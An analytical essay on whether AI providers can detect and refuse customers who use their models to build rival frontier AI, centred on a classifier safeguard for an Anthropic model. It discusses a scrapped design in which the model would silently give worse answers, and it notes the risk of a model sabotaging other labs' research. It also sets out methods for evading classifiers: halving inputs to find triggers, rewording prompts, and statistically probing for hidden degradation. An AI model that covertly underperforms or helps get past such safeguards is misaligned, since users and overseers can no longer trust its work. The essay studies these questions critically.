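# Can AI providers detect and refuse customers who use their models to build rival frontier AI?

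## What providers forbid and what they can see

A few companies sell access to the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Most business customers use these models through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the provider's servers. The customer's software sends it text and gets back a response, and the provider bills by the amount of text.

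These models now write software well enough to help build other AI models, so a company competing with Anthropic can rent Claude to do part of the work. All three providers restrict this in their contracts, though the wording differs. In June 2026 Anthropic also began enforcing part of its ban with software that checks requests to its model Claude Fable 5. The main concern is frontier AI development, which is work on building the most capable general-purpose models. It includes large-scale pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), the systems that spread training across thousands of chips, and the design of those chips. A rival developer is an organisation that does this work in competition with the provider.

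### The contract terms

Anthropic has the widest ban. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The terms list training a competing model as one example of a breach, and a separate interpretation clause provides that such examples do not limit the rule. Customers also may not resell access without approval, duplicate the service, or help anyone else do these things. They may still use Claude to power products they offer to their own users.

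The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement says customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its offerings. Customers may, however, use outputs to build models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they do not share those models with others, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, a newer version of the business agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the consumer contract that took effect the same day, contains a shorter version of the ban with no exceptions.

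Google's wording falls between the two. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* say customers may not "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". This applies even if Gemini's outputs aren't used as training data, but only if the customer is developing a model. The 2024 version of the terms barred attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models, and the later version extends this ban to any component of the services.

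Two cases show how the clauses differ. Suppose a start-up is training its own large chatbot from scratch and uses a provider's model to debug the training code. Anthropic and Google forbid this fairly plainly. Whether OpenAI does depends on how one reads "use Output to develop". Read literally, the phrase covers this case, because a corrected line of code is output. But both exceptions concern outputs used as training material, which suggests that the drafters mainly had that use in mind. Now suppose a different firm trains nothing and builds a coding assistant on top of the API. The competition clauses of OpenAI and Google do not cover this, because the firm develops no model. Anthropic's might, since Anthropic sells its own coding assistant. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines "competing", while Google gives examples, the Gemini API and its developer tool AI Studio.

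Providers probably have enough legal power to cut off customers who build rival models. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the competition clause, and it may end any contract without cause on 30 days' notice. OpenAI may also limit or suspend access when a customer violates its agreement. It is harder for a provider to form a reasonable belief about which customers are breaking the rules.

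### Distillation, development help and ordinary AI work

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, saves the answers and trains another model to imitate them. Providers object when customers do this without permission. OpenAI's fine-tuning exception lets customers train OpenAI's own models this way. A useful training set needs many examples, so distillation tends to leave traces in a provider's records, such as high volume and long runs of prompts built on the same template.

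Development help means using a model to do engineering or research for a rival's project, without training on the model's outputs. An engineer might ask why a training job slows down when it moves from 1,000 chips to 4,000, paste in the relevant code and get back a twenty-line fix. The fix could help the rival a great deal, but the exchange is short and need not be repeated, and a group running weather simulations on a large cluster could send something similar.

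Ordinary AI work is everything else that people do with AI models. Companies build applications on an API or fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a modest amount of data for a narrow task. Students train small models to learn how training works, and academics test models for errors and bias. Providers want to leave this work alone, partly because these people are their customers.

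The contracts do not match these distinctions exactly. A firm that fine-tunes a small, freely available model on Claude's answers and sells it as a customer-service assistant is distilling in the technical sense, and may well be breaking Anthropic's terms, but it is not developing frontier AI. A provider that enforces its contract against every violation will therefore act against many customers who pose little threat to it. If it enforces the contract only against frontier work, it needs a way to identify that work.

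Knowing that a customer is a rival developer only partly helps a provider identify which requests contribute to a rival model. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic said it expected major technology companies, including some other frontier AI developers, to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. These developers also have payroll systems and public websites to maintain, so although some of their requests advance a rival model, most may not.

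### What a provider can observe

A provider can read everything that a customer's software sends to the model and everything the model sends back. A model can only work on what it receives, so the software has to send any relevant documents, earlier messages and source code along with the question. Coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, can expose a large part of a project this way, because the contents of the files they read pass through the provider's servers. To act on the customer's computer, an agent issues tool calls, which are structured instructions such as "run this test". The customer's software carries them out and sends back the results as text, often with error messages and performance figures.

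The provider also holds records about the account. Google listed many of these in its 2024 terms: billing history, the amount of text in each prompt and response, safety filters triggered, authentication details, device identifiers and IP addresses. These records can help show that two accounts are linked, but they don't reveal what a customer is building.

OpenAI may also use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It classes inputs and outputs that break its restrictions, including the competition ban, as abusive content, which it may keep after the contract ends. After suspending or terminating a customer, it may share information about such content if reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties. Anthropic treats customers' content as their confidential information and may use it only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract.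 That seems to allow it to enforce the competition clause, but passing a suspect's prompts to another provider looks harder to justify.

The provider can see little outside the conversation. It sees a training script but not the computing cluster that will run it, and a class exercise and a frontier training run may differ only in a few numbers in a configuration file that the customer never sends. It also cannot see the customer's other tools. A developer can ask one provider for design advice, use another for debugging, and keep the most revealing work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run privately.

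Providers also cannot see a customer's purpose unless the customer states it or the material reveals it. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. But a customer who is knowingly breaking the contract has an incentive to lie.

Providers see even less when people use their models through another company's application. OpenAI calls anyone who uses an application that a customer has built on its API an "End User", and a single customer account can carry the traffic of thousands of End Users whom OpenAI has never dealt with. The payment details, and often the network address, are the customer's. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for its End Users and can ask it to suspend one of them, but someone has to identify that user first.

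Finally, some customers negotiate for privacy. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to larger businesses, stores prompts flagged by its abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, during which authorised employees may assess them and contact the customer. Customers can request an opt-out from this logging. A provider could still screen such a customer's requests as they arrive, but it would have no history in which to look for patterns. This makes distillation much harder to detect, because the evidence for it is a pattern across requests. The missing history matters less when a single request is revealing, provided that the automatic check catches it as it arrives.

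Anthropic acknowledged in February that it knew less about exactly how outsiders use its models than about how its own staff use them.

### Measuring a usage classifier

No company can have people read millions of conversations a day, so providers first screen them with a usage classifier, an automated system that reads requests, responses or a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and flags forbidden uses. The classifier typically gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the score above which it takes action.

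Four measures describe how well this works, and they are easy to confuse. Take 1,000 requests, with figures invented for the purpose:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Permitted uses | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all requests that really break the rule: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- **Recall** is the share of real violations that the classifier flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
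- **False positive rate** is the share of permitted uses that it wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged requests that really are violations: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Nearly three-quarters of the alarms here are false for a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Permitted uses outnumber violations so heavily that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false alarms than real ones. Counting customers instead of requests may give quite different results, because a single violator can send one request or a million.

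A provider also cannot calculate recall for this rule on live traffic, because nobody knows how many violations the classifier missed. It can measure recall on test requests that it has labelled itself, but those include only the violations its staff thought of. Even a careful human reviewer may be unable to sort the 67 flagged requests correctly, since the difference between a violation and a permitted use is often the purpose, which may not be clear from the request.

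### Two reasons to enforce

One reason for the ban is commercial. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, quoted what appears to be Anthropic's explanation, that customers who train competing models on Claude's outputs are using the company's "infrastructure and investment" to build direct competitors. Anthropic's contract also suggests a commercial motive, because it bars unapproved resale, which has little to do with safety, in the same sentence as competing products.

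The other reason is the fear of speeding up developers who take fewer precautions. In Section 6.1 of its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic said that even if it keeps the direct risks of its own models low, it may be helping others to build systems just as dangerous "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said this could happen through distillation, leaks of intellectual property, or rivals studying its models to infer how to improve their own. It could also happen because commercial success attracts investment to the industry and large orders for computing power enlarge the supply.

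That list does not include development help. Anthropic added it four months later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which cited Section 6.1 as the motive for the company's new classifiers. Anthropic argued that competing development already breached its terms, and that enforcing them through classifiers avoids accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This seems right, because an unenforced ban slows only the developers who comply. But classifiers don't affect investment or the supply of chips, so even perfect ones would close only some of the routes that worried Anthropic in February.

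Anthropic was also unsure whether acceleration is harmful on balance. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments and the public to adapt. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also bring advanced AI while training methods still resemble today's, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. The company called the question unresolved in February, and in June it still said it was uncertain how severe the risks are.

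Commercial and safety motives would lead a provider to restrict different customers. A competitor with excellent safeguards is a commercial problem but perhaps not a safety problem, while a reckless laboratory that sells nothing could be a safety problem but not a commercial one. A clause about "competing" products fits that laboratory badly. Anthropic's labels reflect both motives. The *System Card* mostly refers to safeguards on frontier model development, but one heading calls them "competitive use safeguards".

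Under either motive, detection depends heavily on who the customer is. A provider can easily catch an engineer who pastes in a file with a rival's name at the top. It is harder to catch a developer that strips out the names, divides the work among several accounts and buys access through a reseller, and that developer may learn from each refusal what to change next time. Whether providers "can detect" rivals is therefore too vague a question to test, but evidence could settle which violators a provider can catch, at what false positive rate, and for how long before they adapt.

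## Choosing what to block and what a block does

The best-documented attempt to block help with frontier AI development is a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but Anthropic added new classifiers to Fable 5 for general sale. When the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation flagged a request, an older model answered and the user saw a notice. For requests flagged as frontier AI development, Anthropic at first chose to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user, but it abandoned that design a day later.

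### The scope of the safeguard

In the system card, Anthropic gave three examples of work it wanted to restrict: building pretraining pipelines (the software that collects, filters and feeds in training text), building distributed training infrastructure, and designing machine-learning accelerators (chips specialised for the calculations AI models need). The examples describe tasks, regardless of who the customer is. A university group designing an experimental AI chip fits the third example, even though it sells nothing that competes with Claude.

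Anthropic soon described the restriction more narrowly. According to Silicon Canals, it told the technology site The Register that the restriction concerned frontier-scale data pipelines for language models and kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Engineers put a lot of work into tuning kernels because a chip with poor ones runs well below its potential speed.

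*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want customers to erode that lead by using Claude to optimise an adversary's chips. Anthropic does not name the chips, but it probably means Chinese ones. This adds national security to the commercial and safety motives for the ban, and it again targets different customers. For example, a careless American developer that trains on ordinary Nvidia chips is a safety problem, but a restriction on kernels for unusual chips does not affect that developer.

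The wider description remains in use alongside the narrower one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a support page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, still lists distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design, along with the kernels. Its *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, describes the same category as requests that "could help with the development of competing AI models". Read literally, that wording covers much more than frontier work and would include the small customer-service model from the previous section, which its maker trained on Claude's answers.

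A provider has some reason to stay vague, since evaders could use a precise list to find the boundary. But vagueness makes it harder for honest customers to plan. A start-up that writes training software for other companies can't tell from these descriptions whether Fable 5 will help with its main product.

### Weakening answers in secret

Anthropic rewrote this part of the system card on June 11, after several writers had copied the original. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces the key passage. Unlike the other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would take over. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods as examples.

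- **Prompt modification** changes the text before the model reads it. The provider's software might add an instruction to keep the answer general, for instance.
- **Steering vectors** act on the numbers that a model computes internally. Researchers look for a pattern in those numbers that goes with some behaviour, often by comparing the model's activity on two contrasting sets of texts. They then add or subtract that pattern while the model writes its answer.
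- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of parameters, often extra ones, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A provider can switch such an addition on for flagged requests and leave it off for everyone else.

The passage contained no measure of how much worse the answers would become. Anthropic expected the model to behave much the same, except that it would be less effective at frontier development. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

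These small numbers show how often Anthropic expected the safeguard to act, but not how accurate it was. If traffic means requests, which Anthropic did not specify, 0.03% is 300 in every million. If all 300 were permitted uses, precision would be zero, but the false positive rate would still be only about 0.03%.

Judging by the two numbers together, the safeguard would probably also affect a few customers heavily. If 0.1% of organisations produced nearly all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. They probably send more than average. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%. So even if nearly all customers never encountered the safeguard, it could be a routine problem for a company that builds training infrastructure, whether or not that company competes with Anthropic.

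### The objections and the reversal

Anthropic published the policy, but in a 319-page card, and the launch post named only the other classifiers. Users also could not tell whether the safeguard was acting on a particular answer, and most of the anger was about this.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned". In machine-learning research, most ideas fail for ordinary reasons, so an engineer who asks for a faster data loader and gets a slow one will probably conclude that the idea was bad or the problem hard. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported a related worry, that academics would be unable to benchmark the model properly. Their scores would reflect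 both the model's ability and the effect of a safeguard they could not see.

I think the best argument against secrecy comes from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the ban itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argues that the harm depends on how many people suspect the safeguard is affecting them, which can be far more than the number it affects. If it acts on 0.03% of requests but users worry about 3%, the worry does more damage than an open downgrade would. He would therefore have preferred a visible safeguard that fired ten times as often. Anthropic also could not easily have reassured these users, because they would see no notice whether or not the safeguard had acted.

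The hidden safeguard also conflicted with Anthropic's own safety work. In the same card, Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. The safeguard would have deliberately had a similar effect. A developer that received oddly poor work could not have distinguished Anthropic's intervention from sabotage by the model, which would have made real sabotage harder to notice. In the first version of the card, the section on this risk had a footnote about the alignment of models with these safeguards. Anthropic deleted it as irrelevant after the design changed.

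Other critics questioned Anthropic's motive. Lambert asked why it had not used a classifier and an open downgrade, as it did for biology, and took the difference as a sign that it was protecting its market position. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. Ball wrote that the "secret sabotage" lent weight to the claim that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Neither criticism shows what Anthropic's motive was, but the secrecy made its safety explanation harder to believe.

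Mowshowitz also pointed out, in partial defence, that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, often in ways users can't see, so people who demand complete openness are asking for something no provider offers. But limits that come from training usually apply to everyone, so outsiders can find them by testing the model. A safeguard that weakens only the answers to flagged requests gives some customers a different product under the same name.

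On June 10 Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, its previous flagship model, and the user would see this every time. According to the revised card, the response depends on where the request comes from. In the Claude apps, the older model answers and the user gets a notice. The API by default refuses the request and gives a machine-readable reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer. The label for this category is "frontier_llm".

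The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the change but said that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better. Others objected that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's.

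### Does secrecy allow a narrower safeguard?

Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

A notice does help an evader, because it shows whether each request triggered the classifier. Suppose a file has 64 passages and one of them triggers the classifier. The evader can send half the file, see whether the notice appears, and keep halving the suspicious part until it finds the passage, which takes six requests. It can then reword that passage until the notice stops appearing. This assumes that a single passage is responsible and that the classifier behaves consistently, but similar searches work under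 looser assumptions.

To catch reworded requests too, the provider widens the classifier's target to include requests that resemble forbidden ones, and these include some permitted work. Mowshowitz quoted two users who were already describing such rewording, perhaps jokingly. One claimed that Fable 5 would help with interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, as long as the prompts kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve".

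But an evader could also probe the hidden version, because Anthropic had announced that it existed. The evader could run the same task with and without the material it suspected of triggering the safeguard, then compare the results. This works well for kernels, since anyone can measure how fast a kernel runs. In a hypothetical case where Fable 5 normally solves a kernel problem in 60% of attempts and the safeguard cuts this to 30%, an evader would need about 40 attempts under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the safeguard cut success only to 50%, the evader would need about 385 attempts under each condition.

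Hiding the safeguard can therefore mean that a rival needs dozens or hundreds of probes to detect it instead of one, though a well-funded laboratory could automate them. The calculation also shows a limit that Anthropic's explanation leaves out, which is that subtler degradation stays hidden longer but withholds less help. If the degradation is severe enough to slow a rival much, a rival that suspects it can also measure it. An independent researcher with no reason to run such tests would take the longest to notice.

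Secrecy also makes a safeguard harder to improve, because customers can't report a mistaken flag they never saw. Since the reversal, users have been able to report mistaken flags in Claude's apps, and API customers can file an appeal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, such reports help the company narrow its safeguards. While flags were hidden, Anthropic's staff could still have reviewed a sample of the flagged requests, but without the customer's explanation of what the work was for.

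The public evidence does not show how many extra false alarms the visible version caused. Anthropic left the 0.03% estimate out of the revised card and did not replace it. It acknowledged that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and that precision still needed work. Anthropic's launch post reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but that figure is a share of sessions and covers cybersecurity, biology and distillation.

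By September, Anthropic described frontier development as one of the categories with "low volumes of false positives". It has used this to justify charging for refused requests, a measure meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. If the claim is right, a visible safeguard became fairly narrow within three months, and the trade-off was less severe than the June statement implied. But a classifier that rarely fires also produces few false positives, so Anthropic could have reached a low volume by letting more violations through.

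Charging for refused requests is a modest deterrent. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). If the model refuses a 10,000-token request before writing anything, the customer pays 10 cents, so a thousand failed probes of that length cost $100. That is very little money for a laboratory training a frontier model, and honest customers pay the same charge when the model refuses their requests by mistake.

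### Five ways to respond

A provider that suspects a violation can do at least five things, and they differ in what they reveal.

| Response | What an honest user learns | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with a reason | The request set off an alarm and needs another route | Whether this wording gets through |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The same, and which model answered | The same, and it also gets a usable answer |
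| Degrade silently | Nothing, and may trust a poor answer | Little at first, more from repeated comparisons |
| Warn, but answer in full | The provider finds the request suspicious | Where the alarm lies, at no immediate cost |
| Ban the account | Access has ended, perhaps without knowing which request caused it | The account is lost; a delayed ban can hide the trigger |

Users learn the same thing about the classifier from a refusal as from a fallback. Fallback is better for honest users, because after a false alarm they still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one. It also gives evaders more than a refusal would, and how much more depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. In June the gap was fairly wide. An Anthropic executive told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other frontier models.

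An honest user may not know what triggered the fallback, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected applications. Anthropic suggests that after switching back to Fable 5, "editing your previous message before retrying often helps". This is sensible advice for someone caught by accident, but an evader would also try it first. Customers in cybersecurity and biology can apply for verification programmes that give them wider access, but Anthropic's support pages on fallback mention no such programme for AI developers.

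A false alarm can affect how long a provider keeps a customer's data, as well as the answer the customer gets. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run the new classifiers, and for up to two years when it flags a policy violation. Microsoft restricted the model internally because of the retention rule.

Warnings inconvenience honest users the least, and they may be enough for a customer who has misunderstood the contract. A determined rival can ignore a warning and keep the model's answers, so a warning works against a rival only if the provider follows up, for example by asking the customer to explain the project.

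A ban restricts a single account more than any other response. Because it also cuts off a rival developer's routine work, such as its payroll code, it is a harsh response to one ambiguous request. How much a ban hurts an evader depends on how easily it can open another account. Mowshowitz wrote that individual bans are almost useless against the foreign adversaries Anthropic had in mind, but he listed them among the acceptable alternatives to secret degradation.

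A single flagged request is weak evidence of a violation. A visible fallback therefore seems the best response to it, because a mistake does little harm to an honest user. A ban makes more sense after many flags, or after a check on the customer turns up other evidence. Silent degradation is the worst of the five for honest users. It slows probing, but it least slows the well-funded developers, who have the most to gain from probing.

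### The safeguard on later models

Anthropic kept the visible version but has not applied it to every strong model since. A US export-control order took Fable 5 off the market for part of June. *Redeploying Fable 5* described an improved classifier, which addressed a cybersecurity bypass. The next major release, Claude Opus 5 in July, has no frontier-development classifier. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle* (2026) reported that Opus 5's safeguards were similar to those of Opus 4.8 but stronger in cybersecurity.

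That leaves a large gap, because the two models are close in ability. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described the new model as close to the "frontier intelligence" of Fable 5 at half the price. A rival developer that ran into the safeguard on Fable 5 in August could switch to Opus 5 and lose little, without disguising its work. That comparison is general, and Fable 5 may have a larger lead in kernel or chip design. But if Anthropic considered Opus 5's help with these tasks safe to sell, the safeguard could only have been protecting Fable 5's advantage over Opus 5.

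Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. The introduction to its system card describes the additional safeguards as covering areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the table of contents has no section on frontier development. The support page, however, shows that the classifier was still running. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it names the fallback models for biology (Opus 5) and cybersecurity (Opus 4.8), but not one for frontier development.

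Opus 5.5, also released in September, brought the classifier to the cheaper Opus line. Anthropic describes it as similar to the one on the Fable models and gives kernels for certain accelerators as its example. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, which answers them without a frontier-development check. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the newer model matches Fable 5.1 on most work, so the safeguard now covers two product lines of roughly equal ability but not the model just below them. This may be deliberate, since a provider that wants to keep rivals a step behind needs to restrict only its best models and can lift the restriction on older ones as newer models surpass them.

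The product page for Opus 5.5 also gives a little evidence of how the classifier treats permitted work. Anthropic ran its benchmarks with the safeguards on, and when they intervened on frontier-development tasks, Opus 5 completed the work. The company said interventions of all kinds probably lowered the benchmark scores, but it didn't say how many there were. Because Anthropic was testing its own model, any intervention on frontier-development tasks affected a permitted use, though the same text from a rival developer might have been a violation.

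The developer documentation on refusals covers Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 but does not list the newer Fable 5.2, so customers can't tell from it whether Fable 5.2 has the same safeguard. There is even less information about other companies. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. OpenAI and Google restrict competing development in their contracts, but those clauses don't show whether either company screens requests for development help.

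The revised section of the Fable 5 card, the support pages and the developer documentation give no recall or precision figure for this classifier. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% was for the abandoned version. Anthropic later said the category has among the lowest false positive rates, but did not give the rates. Without a recall figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier raises few false alarms because it recognises frontier work well or because it misses most of that work.

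## Recognising frontier AI development in ordinary-looking code

A classifier for frontier AI development has to find a small amount of relevant work in a very large amount of other programming. Most of the relevant code does what other programs also do, such as moving data between machines, multiplying matrices and recording results. A project usually counts as frontier development because of its scale and purpose, which a single request may not reveal.

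### How much traffic is programming

The March report of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, found that tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site (Anthropic, 2026). The June report put these occupations at roughly 30% of Claude usage (Anthropic, 2026). Programming is more common in work done by agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public API. Coding is also moving to the API, where the share of computer and mathematical tasks has risen by 14% since August 2025 while falling by 18% on Claude.ai, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

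Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In 56% of them, people were mainly writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents. Another 17% were mainly for operating software, which includes deploying it, configuring it and running pipelines. Even in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, software development made up 8.7% of sessions and the upkeep of computer systems 7%, according to The Decoder.

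None of these figures separates machine learning from other programming. The occupational category includes both people who train models and people who build websites. The June report lists "AI agent design" as a group of requests that grows at weekends, but designing an agent usually means building an application on an existing model. The closest public number is Anthropic's launch estimate that the first version of its safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. If that figure and the 30% were shares of the same total, the safeguard would have affected about one programming request in a thousand.

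Data from other companies doesn't fill the gap. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. But according to Antoine Buteau's summary of the study, its content categories come from about 0.25% of prompts and responses, and only from customers who opted in. A rival developer trying to conceal its work would probably not opt in.

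### Six requests

A rival developer could plausibly send any of the following six requests, but so could many people who do not work on frontier AI.

A request to fix a stalled distributed training job may not show how large the job is. The chips in such a job work on separate pieces of the calculation and regularly stop to combine their results. If one process skips that step, perhaps because its share of the data ran out early, the others wait for it indefinitely. University laboratories, banks training fraud detectors and students with two graphics cards all run into this problem. A log can show the scale, for example by numbering the processes up to 4,095, and so can settings that split one model across hundreds of chips. Without such evidence, the provider sees only a loop that one process leaves too early, and the fix is the same for 2 chips as for 4,096. Some stalls occur mainly on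 large clusters, such as those caused by one faulty network link among thousands, so the fault itself is occasionally a clue.

Removing duplicates from a text corpus is at least as ordinary. Search companies do it, and so do law firms sorting millions of emails for a lawsuit. A standard method cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, reduces these to a compact fingerprint, and compares fingerprints to find near-copies. Anthropic lists deduplication among the steps it used to clean the training data for Fable 5. A corpus of trillions of tokens suggests pretraining, and other steps in the same pipeline can also reveal the code's purpose. For example, a model developer deletes passages containing questions from AI benchmarks to avoid inflating its test scores, but a law firm has no reason to do this. However, an engineer can ask for the fingerprinting function alone, and a law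 firm could use that same function unchanged.

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes a model's parameters. Developers usually raise it over the first steps and then lower it gradually, and anyone who trains a neural network has to choose such a schedule. The best clues here are the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, because a common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

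6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a student's model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, or roughly five million times fewer. A classifier that had the parameter and token counts could easily tell the two projects apart. However, engineers often write schedules as proportions, such as a warm-up over the first 2% of steps, so a request may contain no absolute numbers.

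Matrix kernels are harder to disguise, although physicists, games programmers and graphics-programming students write them too. The matrix sizes may match the layers of a known type of large model. A kernel that also calculates gradients, which training uses to update the parameters, is probably not for running a finished model. Most importantly, a fast kernel has to use a particular chip's instructions, so an engineer working on an unusual accelerator can't hide which chip it is. This may be one reason why Anthropic singled out such kernels when it described its safeguard more narrowly. But a university group evaluating the same chip would need similar code, so identifying the chip doesn't establish the code's purpose. A provider can learn very little from a kernel for a common Nvidia chip with round numbers for the matrix sizes.

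A provider can learn almost everything about a project from a full training log, which may list the accelerators, the tokens processed, benchmark scores and the model's internal name. But the developer can instead export a small table, rename the columns A to D and ask which setting did best. Scientists in every field ask for this kind of help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported that, in a study of research use, people were analysing data in 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions.

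Finally, a customer might ask for help repairing a cluster scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which machines. Hospitals, film studios and weather services all use them. If the request includes an inventory of 20,000 accelerators, most of them reserved for two months by a job called "pretrain", that is strong evidence of frontier scale. It is weaker evidence of a violation, because the customer may be a cloud company that rents out its chips and trains nothing itself. Without the inventory, the provider may see only an ordinary bug, such as a wrongly set priority or a job that never releases its memory.

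A rival developer may not need to hide its scale, because some of the work is small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large open-weight models, took less computing capacity to develop than one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides. Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually have to test them at scale. Clues of scale may therefore appear only late in a project, after the model has given much of its help.

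As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 1,000 requests about stalled jobs comes from a rival frontier developer. If rivals and other customers are equally likely to send a particular stripped-down request, the chance that it came from a rival is still 0.1%, whatever classifier reads it. Now suppose a log with more than 4,000 processes appears in 20% of rivals' requests and 0.02% of everyone else's. In a million requests, about 200 from rivals and 200 from other customers would include such a log, so a request that includes one has about a 50% chance of coming from a rival. But a classifier that requires this clue would catch at most 20% of rivals' requests.

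### The contrast with biology

Biology classifiers start with an easier task, because the subject of a request is often a warning in itself. Governments publish lists of dangerous pathogens, but nobody could compile a similar list of matrix multiplications that indicate frontier AI development. A request for help making a listed pathogen spread more easily is alarming whoever sends it. The sender can't leave out the pathogen as easily as an engineer can leave out a chip count, because useful instructions depend on the organism.

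Requests about biology can be ambiguous too. *Frontier Mitigations*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, notes that knowledge about pathogens helps people develop vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. A filter based on subject matter can also block harmless questions. Understanding AI gave "What is protein?" as an example of how strict Fable 5's filters were. A provider that fears a catastrophe may accept such mistakes and restrict a wide area of biology, but an equally wide filter on programming would cover about a third of what people do with Claude.

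### Choosing and labelling examples

Anthropic has published little about how it built its classifier for frontier development, but the Frontier Model Forum describes the usual methods. The quickest to set up is to give a language model written instructions for judging whether a conversation breaks the rule. The instructions are easy to adjust, but running another language model on every request adds cost and delay. Training a model specifically for the task takes more development, but the resulting classifier usually costs less per request and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it. Simple pattern-matching programs run faster than either. For this rule, they might search for chip names or large process counts and send any matches to a slower classifier.

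A provider needs examples of both forbidden and permitted requests to train a classifier. Anthropic wrote rules describing permitted and restricted content and used them to generate artificial examples for its Constitutional Classifiers, which defend against jailbreaks. The same approach could work for frontier development, but a model used to generate requests from frontier engineers may fill them with words like "pretraining" and "trillion". The classifier would then learn to detect those words and might miss an engineer who pastes in an error message and types "fix this".

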